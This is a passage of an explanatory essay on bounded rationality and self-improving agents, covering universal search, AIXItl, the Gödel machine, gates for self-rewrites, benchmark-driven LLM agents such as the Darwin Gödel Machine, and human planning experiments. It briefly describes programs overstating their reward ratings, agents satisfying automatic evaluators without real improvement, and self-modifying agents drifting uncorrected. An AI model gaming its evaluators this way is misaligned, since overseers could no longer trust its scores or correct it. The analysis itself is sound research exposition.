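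Halpern and Pass consider the objection that their framework can explain too much, because a theorist can turn almost any strategy into an equilibrium by charging enough for all the others. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. They also suggest testing the memory explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If players then behave differently, remembering the round number may have been a burden. But a visible counter could also draw attention to the end of the game, so the experiment would have to separate these effects.

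### Games with no equilibrium

Charging for computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one-third. Halpern and Pass consider a version without one, in which a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. They subtract 1 point for using a machine that always makes the same move and 2 points for using one that randomises.

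Against an opponent who chooses all three moves equally often, every move earns 0 on average, so a player can save a point by always playing rock instead of randomising. The opponent should then always play paper, the first player should switch to scissors, and so on. Against an opponent who randomises unevenly, the best reply is again a single fixed move, so no pair of machines is stable.

The same problem can arise without a direct charge for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and further steps cost something. A machine that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so it can never produce exactly one-third. A machine could instead toss twice, assign a move to each of three results and start again after the fourth, but it might then run past any fixed number of steps. Halpern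 and Pass point out that players can still come extremely close to equal probabilities, so neither would gain much by changing machines. They also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if all computation is free, there are finitely many inputs and outputs, and the probabilities and payoffs are computable.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that equilibrium play in repeated two-player zero-sum games needs an amount of randomness proportional to the number of rounds.

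A player can do all the randomising before the game begins, when choosing a program. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose one player picks a random sequence of $n$ moves, stores it in an automaton with $n$ states and repeats it indefinitely. Neyman presents Ben-Porath's result that, when $n$ is large, the opponent gains almost no advantage in the long run unless its automaton is exponentially larger. But with somewhat more than $2^n$ states, the opponent can identify the pattern and win almost every round.

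The absence of an equilibrium does not contradict Russell and Subramanian's argument that a best program always exists, because their chess program faces a fixed population of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, each machine has a best reply, but that reply gives the opponent a reason to change machines, so the task distribution changes whenever a player improves their program.

Some games do not even have a best reply. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, describe a contest to solve as many puzzles as possible from a series of increasing difficulty. Players can use any program whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. For any such program, another whose running time grows as a higher power can solve more puzzles once the game is large enough,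 so the contest is like one where the player who names the larger number wins. They prove that this game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain functions are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. They compare the result to the competition among Bitcoin miners, who keep buying more sophisticated computers to solve the currency's puzzles.

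A fixed time limit rules out this kind of escalation, but an equilibrium may still not exist. In another of their examples, players with at most $T$ steps each play matching pennies, and then the player with more steps left receives a bonus. Generating a random bit takes time, so each player wants to be unpredictable but also wants to avoid using steps to randomise. Because of the bonus, using more computation can lower a player's payoff, even though the rules only limit the number of steps.

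## Machines that search for their own best program

Neither Russell and Subramanian nor Halpern and Pass count the work of finding the agent's program against the agent, although someone has to do that work. *From Grind to Grasp* separates the work of building a resource from the work of using it. Its example is chess endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces left. Building a table takes far more computation than looking up a position, and playing games is an inefficient way to build one.

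If no designer has supplied a good program, the machine has to search for one itself. Computer scientists have devised several methods that do this for a very wide range of problems, and have proved that each is in some sense the best possible. But these optimality claims leave out computational overhead that can be far too large for any real machine.

### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin published universal search in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Given a function $g$ and a value $x$, the task is to find some $y$ for which $g(y) = x$. For example, if $g$ multiplies two numbers, the task is to find factors of $x$.

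Universal search runs all possible programs in parallel. A program $p$ of length $l(p)$ bits receives a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks it by computing $g$, and it stops at the first correct answer. In a simple variant, programs take single steps in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, so program $k$ gets one step in $2^k$.

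Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on the total time as

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot time_p^+(x)$$

Here $time_p^+(x)$ is the time $p$ takes to find a solution plus the time to check it. The limit holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs nobody has thought of. The factor $2^{l(p)}$ depends on the program but not on $x$, so it is the same for a ten-digit number as for a thousand-digit one. This is why computer scientists call universal search optimal up to a constant.

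The table shows the constant at work, for programs that would find and check a solution in one second.

| Length of the program | Limit on the time for universal search |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 60 bits | 37 billion years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10²² years |

A hundred bits is about 13 characters of text, so most useful programs are much longer. $2^{100}$ seconds is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Russell and Subramanian made an exception in their asymptotic standard for cases like a factor of $2^{100}$.

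The factor measures how much faster the machine would be if it already knew which program to run. If a designer supplied the 100-bit program, only one second of work would remain. The factor applies again for every new $x$, because universal search keeps nothing from earlier searches. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an extension that stores successful programs and spends half its time on candidates that begin with the most recent one. If a new problem needs a 100-bit program and the first 80 bits are already stored, the factor falls from $2^{100}$ to a small multiple of $2^{20}$.

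### Searching for proofs

Universal search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps. Another method takes about $c\,n^{2.81}$ steps, but $c$ is so large that the standard method is faster for every practical size. A still faster method may exist, and Hutter constructs an algorithm that would exploit it without anyone having to discover it.

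The algorithm starts from a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It then runs three processes side by side:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, from short to long. When a proof shows that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as the specification within a time limit $t_p$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
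- Process B also gets 10%. It works out the time limits on the list for the current input $x$ and keeps track of the lowest.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest known limit for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program at the start of a run if B has found one. It stops when a program finishes.

Hutter proves that, for every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

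$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

The middle term covers computing the time limit itself, which is usually quick. The constants are

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p) + l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(proof(p)) + 1} \cdot O\!\left(l(proof(p))^2\right)$$

where $l(proof(p))$ is the length of the proof in bits. For large enough inputs, the algorithm therefore takes about five times as long as the fastest program with a proof and a quickly computable time limit. Requiring a proof also avoids a difficulty that Manuel Blum discovered. Some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones.

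The exponential term is now an added constant instead of a multiplying factor. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, and the constant inside the $O$ is 1, then $c_p$ is about $10^{309}$ steps. The factor of five matters only for inputs that would already take a comparable number of steps. As Hutter defines it, the algorithm also starts with an empty list for each input, so it repeats the proof search every time. He calls the constants "tremendous" and suggests reading the result partly as a warning against notation that hides them.

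The algorithm is short because it consists only of the specification and a fixed set of instructions for the three processes. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a problem, judged by how its running time grows, is also among the shortest programs that provably solve it. A longer program can save only a finite number of steps. Those steps can be decisive for an agent with limited time, which is why chess programs contain long tables of openings and endgames.

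### AIXItl

Both methods answer one question and stop. Hutter's AIXItl, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, instead chooses a long series of actions in an unknown environment. It is a computable version of AIXI, the ideal agent that ignores its own computation. AIXItl competes with every program that is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most $t$ steps per action.

Each competing program outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the reward the program will go on to earn. A program could win by overestimating its reward, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their ratings never exceed their expected reward under AIXI's own probabilities. Before its first action, AIXItl checks every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps each program for which it finds such a proof. Then, in every cycle, it runs each admitted program for at most $t$ steps and takes the action with the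 highest rating. A program that runs out of time gets a rating of zero.

The setup takes $O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P})$ steps and each cycle takes $O(2^l \cdot t)$. If $l$ is 100 bits and $t$ is one second, the limit for a single action is again about 4 × 10²² years, ignoring the constant inside the $O$. The setup takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter account of the same agent, points out that universal search has the same factor of $2^l$ but has been applied successfully. It suggests that AIXItl might work in toy environments.

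In return, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any competing program with a short enough proof. This guarantee compares ratings rather than rewards, so it is weaker than it may appear. AIXItl would choose a mediocre chess program with a proof that it will win two games in ten over an excellent one with a proof of only one win in ten. Hutter acknowledges this limitation. He also notes that AIXItl may take consecutive actions from different programs, and the second program may be unable to continue the first one's plan, as often happens when a chess player takes over someone else's game.

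AIXItl also does not belong to the class of programs it outperforms, because it needs about $2^l$ times as long per action. The comparison assumes that the environment waits for AIXItl to act. If it does not, AIXItl would never act during its lifetime on a machine that gives its competitors one second per action.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXItl would receive no reward until it finished its setup. An agent that could reason about its own code might find a short proof that it should abandon the setup and start pressing the lever.

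His Gödel machine is an agent of this kind. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The machine also stores a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code (including the proof searcher), whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the code together with a proof that making the rewrite is worthwhile. The proof has to establish that

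$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the state of the machine at a time $t_1$ in the near future, $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment, and $u$ is the expected utility from then on. Setting the switch to 1 makes the rewrite, and leaving it at 0 keeps the current code running. The $\oplus$ means the rest of the state stays the same. The machine needs time to check the proof and carry out the switch, so it discards the rewrite if $t_1$ is too close.

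The current code includes the proof searcher, so the right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite that further searching might find and the time needed to find it. Suppose a machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns 1 point per second. It has found a rewrite that would earn 2 points per second but delete the proof searcher to free up memory. Switching now is worth 2,000 points. If another 100 seconds of searching would produce a rewrite worth 3 points per second, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points, so the machine should wait. If finding that rewrite would take 600 seconds, waiting is worth 600 + 400 × 3 = 1,800 points, so the machine should switch now.

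Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. This means making the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. It does not mean the machine has the best possible program. A different searcher might have found a better rewrite earlier, and the theorem does not account for time already spent. A machine that spends half its time searching for proofs and never finds one may do worse over its life than its initial problem-solver would have alone.

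The initial searcher is a form of universal search, applied to programs that generate proofs. If such a program $w$ has probability $P(w)$ under the searcher's initial settings, the search takes up to about $1/P(w)$ times as long as running $w$ directly. In a language with 64 equally likely instructions, a ten-instruction program has probability $64^{-10}$, so $1/P(w)$ is about $10^{18}$. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write out its proof, the search could take roughly $10^{21}$ steps, or about 37,000 years at a billion steps per second. The machine can rewrite the searcher to reduce this factor, but the searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

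The proof only has to show which of the two options has the higher value, without calculating either value exactly. Schmidhuber thinks this could be easy for some rewrites, such as one that doubles the speed of part of the searcher in a machine with a long life ahead. He also imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and a supermarket that closes at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route, but it could prove that setting off now is no worse than leaving its plans unchanged. For cases like this, he suggests relaxing the test from > to ≥.

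Thorstad's regress of deciding how to decide takes a different form here, because the machine can reason about its searcher with the same axioms it applies to everything else. Schmidhuber argues that a proof about one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, so each does not need a separate level of reasoning. The difficulty is then finding the proof, because to show that a rewrite is better than waiting, the machine has to prove something about what its own searcher would find. In many environments, it may have no practical way to do this.

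A Gödel machine can change any of its software, but Schmidhuber still distinguishes the machine from its environment. The hardware follows fixed rules, and no rewrite can alter the clock or the input the machine receives. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring instead consider agents that are computed by the environment they act in. An agent's thinking then competes for the same time and space as everything else in that environment. Computation no longer has to be accounted for separately, but there is also no guarantee that the program will keep running as its designer wrote it.

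### Accepting and rejecting rewrites

A self-improving machine must decide which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what an automatic gate for these changes can guarantee if it must always reach a decision. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They score a program 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, however long that takes, and 0 otherwise.

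No gate can be both sound and complete under this score. Suppose a gate were both, and the current program scored 0. One could then write a new program that runs a copy of the gate on its own code and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the new program, it is unsound, because the program is no improvement, and if it rejects the program, it is incomplete, because the program is an improvement.

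Moser and colleagues prove that some weaker goals are also impossible. One such goal is to return a single improvement whenever a proposal generator offers any. No search procedure can do this for every generator, even if it can read the generator's code, because a proposal can depend on the procedure's choice. Tossing coins doesn't help either. If a coin-tossing gate erred with probability at most one third, an ordinary program could act as a perfect gate by working through every possible sequence of tosses and taking the more likely decision.

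A gate that approves a new program only with a proof that it is better, like the Gödel machine's, avoids false approvals if its proof system is sound, but it is incomplete. To prove that the new program is better, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0, which may require proving that the old one runs forever. Moser and colleagues show that every such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

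These results depend on unlimited running time. The procedure can test every proposal if the score counts only answers that arrive within $T$ steps, and if it considers at most $B$ proposals and allows $T_E$ steps to generate each one. It then returns an improvement whenever the proposals generated in time include one. With a thousand proposals, a limit of a million steps per test and 100,000 steps to generate each proposal, this takes about 1.1 billion steps. The self-referring program no longer works because the procedure takes more than $T$ steps to run, so a proposal that contains a copy of the procedure cannot finish before its own test ends.

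The guarantee covers only the limited score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise this score while lowering the unlimited one. Suppose an agent at first solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test, so its limited score is 0 and its unlimited score is 10. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger limit.

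Whether these updates do harm depends on what a late answer is worth. Under the unlimited score, a program that answers correctly after a billion years gets full marks, which is the standard of calculative rationality. If the tasks have real deadlines at $T$ steps, slow answers are worthless and every update is an improvement. If the limit exists only to make testing faster, the updates remove correct late answers that would have been valuable. The impossibility proof applies only to scores that depend solely on a program's eventual outputs, so it does not directly apply to bounded optimality, under which the time of each output also affects the score.

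### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Engineers who build self-improving agents from language models have given up on proving that a change is useful. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews several such systems. One group, which includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, can rewrite its own orchestration code, the software around a language model that organises its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark tests and human-designed evaluation criteria to judge its changes.

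Benchmark testing makes it possible to accept changes whose benefit nobody could prove, but it covers less than a proof. The Gödel machine's proof must account for every later rewrite that a change leads to, while a benchmark measures only how the changed agent performs now. A change could therefore improve the score and still make the agent worse at improving itself. The Huxley Gödel Machine, a related system, tries to correct for this by estimating the long-term success of an agent's whole line of descendants. Zhang and colleagues describe this estimate as a statistical approximation to what the original design would have proved.

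Another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves the evaluators together with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard doesn't shift too quickly. A changing evaluator may be harder to exploit than a fixed benchmark. But Moser and colleagues' analysis suggests that an agent that can predict any automatic evaluator could satisfy it without getting better at the task. Having models evaluate their own work has also had problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models of the time often made their answers worse when they revised them without outside feedback.

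A benchmark score also does not measure the work needed to find the improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes a criterion for recursive self-improvement that includes this work. Each new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. If one improvement takes 1,000 hours of computing and the resulting system needs 900 hours for the next comparable one, that step meets the criterion. If it needs 1,100 hours, the step does not meet the criterion, although the systems are still improving. Progress could still speed up in that case if more computers became available.

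### When imperfect agents modify themselves

A Gödel machine may change even its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a related result for perfectly rational agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak restate this result in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) and examine what happens when the agent is only nearly rational.

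In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. It always takes the option with the highest expected utility, anticipates the effects of changing its policy, and judges those effects by its current utility function. Its beliefs and utilities must depend only on what happens in the world, not on self-modification itself. Under these conditions, the policies it adopts later are never worse than the one it started with, so the option to self-modify does no harm.

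Tětek and colleagues relax the first condition. Their agent may choose an option whose expected utility is up to $\epsilon$ below the best available. It receives between 0 and 1 points at each step and discounts the future, multiplying the value of each further step by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The most it can expect to earn from any moment on is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$. By step $t$, self-modification can have lowered its expected utility from then on by as much as

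$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

compared with keeping its original policy. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent can expect at most 10 points. The possible loss is about 0.1 points at step 23 and 1 point at step 45, and by step 67 it is all 10.

This happens because the agent's error limit applies to discounted utility. Valued from the start, 10 points at step 67 are worth less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of this size may adopt a policy that forfeits them. Heavier discounting speeds up the deterioration. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent can expect up to 100 points, and the possible loss reaches that full amount only at about step 918.

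An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information does not deteriorate in this way. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 points per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 points, however often it modifies itself. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65 points. The losses do not grow because the agent never adopts a policy that is worse according to its own utility function and probabilities, which are nearly correct. Optimisation errors are therefore more dangerous here than wrong information, although computational limits can cause both.

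Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect agent would get worse. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody steps in to correct it. They compare it with an agent that cannot modify itself and stays within $\epsilon$ of the best choice in every situation, which is a demanding standard for a fixed program. They also leave out the computation needed to find a new policy. An agent that had to do this computation might modify itself less often, but it might also accept the first change that looked good enough.

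Demanding a proof would not necessarily prevent the decline. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a rewrite that gained 0.01 points immediately and gave up all points from step 67 onwards would have a slightly positive discounted value. A Gödel machine with this utility function could accept the rewrite if it could prove that further searching offered nothing better. Schmidhuber's example utility function sums rewards over the machine's whole life without discounting, so a machine using it would reject this rewrite.

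## People choosing cheap ways to plan and decide

People also plan with limited time and memory, but psychologists have to infer the programs people run from their behaviour. They can narrow the possibilities by working out which program would be best for a mind with particular limits, then checking whether people behave as if they were running it. Experiments are well suited to this because the experimenter sets the rewards and the task distribution, and can even charge participants for a step of thought.

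### Psychological theories as program problems

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, turn Russell and Subramanian's definition into a method for building psychological theories. They state each theory as an "optimal program problem" with three inputs:

- an environment, or a distribution of environments, to which the person has adapted
- a bounded machine, which is a description of the mind's limits, such as noisy senses, a small memory or the time a mental step takes
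- a utility function, which scores the resulting behaviour.

The solution is the bounded-optimal program for that machine, which Russell and Subramanian call $l_{opt}$. They wanted to design an agent, but here the agent already exists and $l_{opt}$ is a prediction of the program it runs.

The relevant environment may be everyday life rather than the laboratory. The psychologists Anderson and Schooler argued that forgetting is optimal because people in everyday life become less likely to need a piece of information as time passes. The same forgetting can look like a defect in a memory test where older and newer items come up equally often.

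*Computational Rationality* analyses a task in which people hear a tone and see a pattern at once, and must respond aloud to the tone before pressing a key for the pattern. They earn points for speed and lose points if they respond in the wrong order. Because reaction times vary, a shorter gap between the responses earns more points but makes a wrong order more likely. Some psychologists attribute delays in such tasks to a bottleneck that lets the mind select only one response at a time. Others think people can select both at once and delay the second as a strategy. Lewis and colleagues treat each view as a different machine and derive the best program for each under the same points scheme. Comparing the gaps these programs predict with people's actual gaps can help show whether the delay comes from a limit of the mind or from a strategy that the points encourage.

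Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a closely related method called resource-rational analysis. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, defines the best heuristic for a person with brain $B$ by a formula that simplifies to

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \; \big( E[u(result) \mid s_0, h] - E[cost \mid s_0, h] \big)$$

$H_B$ is the set of heuristics the brain can carry out, and $s_0$ is what the person knows when deliberation begins. Like Halpern and Pass, Lieder and Griffiths include a separate penalty for computation. Lieder and Griffiths' formula depends on the current situation through $s_0$, so it is closer to metalevel rationality than to bounded optimality.

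The analysis has five steps. The researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves, proposes a class of algorithms the mind might use and the resources they use, finds the best algorithm in the class, and tests its predictions. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Lieder applied this to anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay close to whatever number the person had in mind beforehand. In his model, people start from that number and adjust it step by step until another step would take more time than it is worth. As an invented example, suppose an estimate starts 32 units from the truth, each adjustment halves the error, and the person loses 1 point per unit of error and 3 points per adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce the loss from error by 16, 8 and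 4 points, but a fourth would reduce it by only 2. The person should therefore stop with an error of 4, which leaves the estimate biased towards the starting number. If each adjustment loses 5 points instead, the person should stop one step earlier, with an error of 8. The model therefore predicts more bias when taking time is penalised more heavily and less when errors are, and two experiments confirmed both predictions.

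### Deciding from a few imagined outcomes

People often seem to decide after considering only one or two possibilities. In one study, participants predicted quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median predictions were close to those of an ideal predictor who knew the real distribution of baking times. But individual predictions varied about as much as they would if each person had thought of a few cakes and answered from those. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) investigated in *One and Done?* whether considering so few possibilities could be the best policy.

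The numbers in the following example are illustrative. A person has to choose between A and B, and A is right with probability 0.7. The person's beliefs contain this information, but the only way to use it is to imagine outcomes one at a time. A is right in 70% of the outcomes that come to mind, and the person follows the majority. If $p$ is the probability that A is right and $q$ is the probability that most samples favour A, the choice is right with probability

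$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

A right choice earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Acting takes one second, and so does each sample.

| Samples | Probability of choosing A | Probability of being right | Points per decision | Seconds per decision | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 6 | 0.045 |

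Always choosing A would be right 70% of the time, so someone who takes one sample makes noticeably worse choices than their beliefs support. Yet in a minute that person makes 30 decisions and earns 4.8 points on average, while someone who takes five samples makes 10 decisions and earns 2.7. The advantage of taking one sample depends on another decision always being ready. If they had only one decision to make and no hurry, five samples would be better.

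Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible values of $p$, treating them as equally likely, instead of fixing it at 0.7. They found that with equal gains and losses, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about 10 times as long as drawing a sample. (By their formula, the exact changeover from one sample to three is at 9.) If $p$ were always 0.7, as in the example, the changeover would come at about 3.8, because extra samples help most when $p$ is around that value. They help little when $p$ is near 0.5, or when it is near 1 and the first sample is nearly always right. Policies that stop early when the samples agree need about the same number of samples on average. One sample also remains best over a wide range of sampling times when there are as many as 32 options.

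Sometimes a person earns more by guessing than by taking even one sample before each choice. Suppose a right choice earns \$1, a wrong one loses nothing, and choosing and sampling take a second each. In 100 seconds, a person who guesses makes 100 choices, is right about half the time, and earns about \$50. Someone who takes one sample before each choice makes only 50 choices, and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

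If people choose their sample size sensibly, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this with 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of several outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples from how often people chose the most likely outcome, and measured the stakes by how much people could gain by always choosing it. The two were positively correlated (0.61), as predicted, but the experiments differed in many other ways and nobody observed the samples directly.

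Small samples often miss rare events. For example, three samples miss an event with a 5% chance about 86% of the time. People who learn the odds from experience do tend to behave as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warrant.

An agent that can draw only a few samples of possible outcomes could favour the outcomes that matter most. Lieder calculates that it should imagine an outcome $o$ with a frequency proportional to $p(o) \cdot |u(o) - \bar{u}|$, where $p(o)$ is its probability, $u(o)$ its utility and $\bar{u}$ the average utility of past events. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of losing 100 points and a 99% chance of winning 1, and $\bar{u}$ is 0. The weights are 1 and 0.99, so the agent should imagine the loss about half the time, then correct for this oversampling. With few samples, the correction is imperfect and some exaggeration remains. This would explain why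 people overestimate the frequency of events such as terrorist attacks and lottery wins. In his experiment, the overestimates were larger for events that people considered more extreme.

### An experiment on planning

These tests rely on final choices, which many different programs could produce. In 2022, a Princeton-led team published four online experiments that recorded how people planned.

In the first experiment, participants guided a cartoon spider through a web of 17 circles. Each circle apart from the starting point hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. The spider made three moves along one of eight possible routes and collected whatever lay on it. Before moving, participants could click on circles to reveal their values, but each click meant a three-second wait. They could click only on circles next to the start or one they had already revealed,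 and they could stop and move at any time. Every two points added one cent to their pay.

The team recruited 104 people in the United States and analysed the 95 who passed a quiz on the rules and finished. Each played 25 rounds after several practice rounds. The clicks showed the steps that people normally plan in their heads, and the wait made each step take time.

The researchers computed the best strategy using a Markov decision process whose actions are computations, the kind of model Hay and colleagues had applied to search. Its states are the more than four billion possible patterns of revealed values, and each click subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$. A hidden circle counts as 0, the average of its possible values.

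The first click is worth 3.75 points. Half the time it reveals a gain, which averages 7.5 points, and the planner takes a route through that circle. Otherwise the planner takes another route and expects 0 points. The researchers found that the best strategy makes no clicks if $\lambda$ is higher than 3.75. For lower values of $\lambda$, standard methods for solving such processes give the best click in every state. The researchers did not know how much a three-second wait and the effort of clicking mattered to each person, so they estimated $\lambda$ from that person's clicks. They then tested the model on rounds they had left out of the estimate.

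People came close to the best strategy. They earned 0.92 fewer points per round than was possible with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. In 81.5% of clicks, they explored a route that was currently the most promising or tied for it. The best strategy does so in 75% to 100% of clicks, depending on $\lambda$, and random clicking does so in 52%. Like the best strategy, people tended to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, though they responded to this lead less strongly than they should have.

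The optimal model best predicted the clicks of 45 participants. Some version of best-first search, a heuristic that always explores the most promising route, best predicted the clicks of another 41. Best-first search is nearly optimal in this task, so the first experiment could not show whether people were adapting to the task or plan this way in every task.

The second experiment, with 298 participants, changed the layout to four separate paths of five steps each and varied where the large rewards and penalties appeared. For one group, extreme values could appear anywhere on a path. For another, they appeared only on the first step, so the best strategy was to check the start of each path before going further along any of them. For a third, they appeared only on the last step, which held 20 points with probability 2/3 and −40 with probability 1/3. The best strategy for this group was to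 follow one path to its end before trying another. Participants adapted their order of clicking to their environment. No standard search method could account for all three groups, but when extreme values could appear anywhere, a version of best-first search predicted people's clicks better than the optimal model did.

The third experiment let its 291 participants click on the circles in any order. When the largest values were at the ends of the routes, people usually started there and worked backwards. When all positions had the same range of values, clicking the first or second circle on a route was equally good under the best strategy, but people strongly preferred the first. They revealed circles in forward order 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the optimal model. This habit barely lowered their scores.

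In the fourth experiment, 93 people acted as travel agents and looked up hotel prices to find a cheap route across an island. They again preferred to work forwards, and the optimal model predicted their searches best only after the researchers added this preference to it. People still searched out of order in 7% of look-ups, and were more likely to when it was more useful.

Across the four experiments, the optimal model outperformed flexible combinations of older heuristics in seven of eight environments. This is good evidence that people adjust how they plan as well as how much. But every revealed value stayed on the screen, the spider always went where participants sent it, and the webs were small. The results may not carry over to planning that people do in their heads, where they have more to remember and the consequences are less certain.

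### Learning that changes what is cheap

In the spider task, each click cost the same in every round. But practice can make some mental steps easier, and then the best way to think depends on what a person has already learned. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) study this with melodies in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*.

In their model, a learner stores a melody as a short set of instructions, such as "go up three steps from D", instead of as a list of notes. They call these instructions a program, but in an agent's terms they are its solution, and the agent program is the procedure that finds them. The learner prefers instructions $\pi$ with a low value of

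$$d(X, \hat{X} \mid \pi) + \beta R_{mem}(\pi \mid L_{glob}, L_{loc})$$

The first term counts the notes on which the reproduced melody $\hat{X}$ differs from the real one, $X$. The second is the length of the instructions multiplied by $\beta$, the importance of saving memory. $L_{loc}$ and $L_{glob}$ are libraries of patterns the learner has found in the current melody and in earlier ones. Patterns in a library take less memory to reuse and are easier to find.

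The model limits how many candidate instructions the learner can consider and how far back it can revise earlier guesses. If a melody begins D, E, F, B, the learner may store it as a rising scale with one wrong note. If three more Bs follow, a learner who can still revise may replace this with a rise followed by a repeated B, while one who can no longer revise keeps the poorer description.

In an online experiment, people learned melodies note by note, recalled them and chose continuations. Their errors tended to simplify the melodies, and they slowed down where the model placed a boundary between patterns. The model with both libraries predicted individual recall and continuations better than models with one library, with fixed rules, or with only repeated chunks. The model includes the effort of searching, so a learner may never find the best description, and two people with the same abilities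 may learn different patterns if they hear the melodies in a different order. The experiment tested only sequences of notes, so it doesn't show whether people build up their planning strategies in the same way.

### Who finds the best program

Critics have long doubted that minds could carry out the calculations that rational models describe. Vul and colleagues cite a 2011 argument by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and that even adequate approximations require too much computation. Six variables can form more than three million possible patterns of cause and effect.

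A similar objection applies to finding the best program. A strategy for the spider task specifies what to do in each of four billion states. Even with two choices in each state, the number of possible strategies would have more than a billion digits. If people cannot search through these strategies, it seems odd to explain their behaviour by saying that they use the best one.

Lewis and colleagues reply that the person, like Russell and Subramanian's agent, only has to run the program. The scientist's optimisation stands in for whatever process shaped the mind, such as evolution, culture or practice, and shows the most that such a process could achieve. This is a fair answer for abilities with a long history, such as seeing or walking, but it works less well for the spider task, because people adapted within half an hour to webs that nobody had seen before. The Princeton team acknowledged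 that they could not explain how people learn so quickly. The obvious shortcut, a myopic rule that evaluates one computation at a time, scored poorly and predicted people's clicks poorly.

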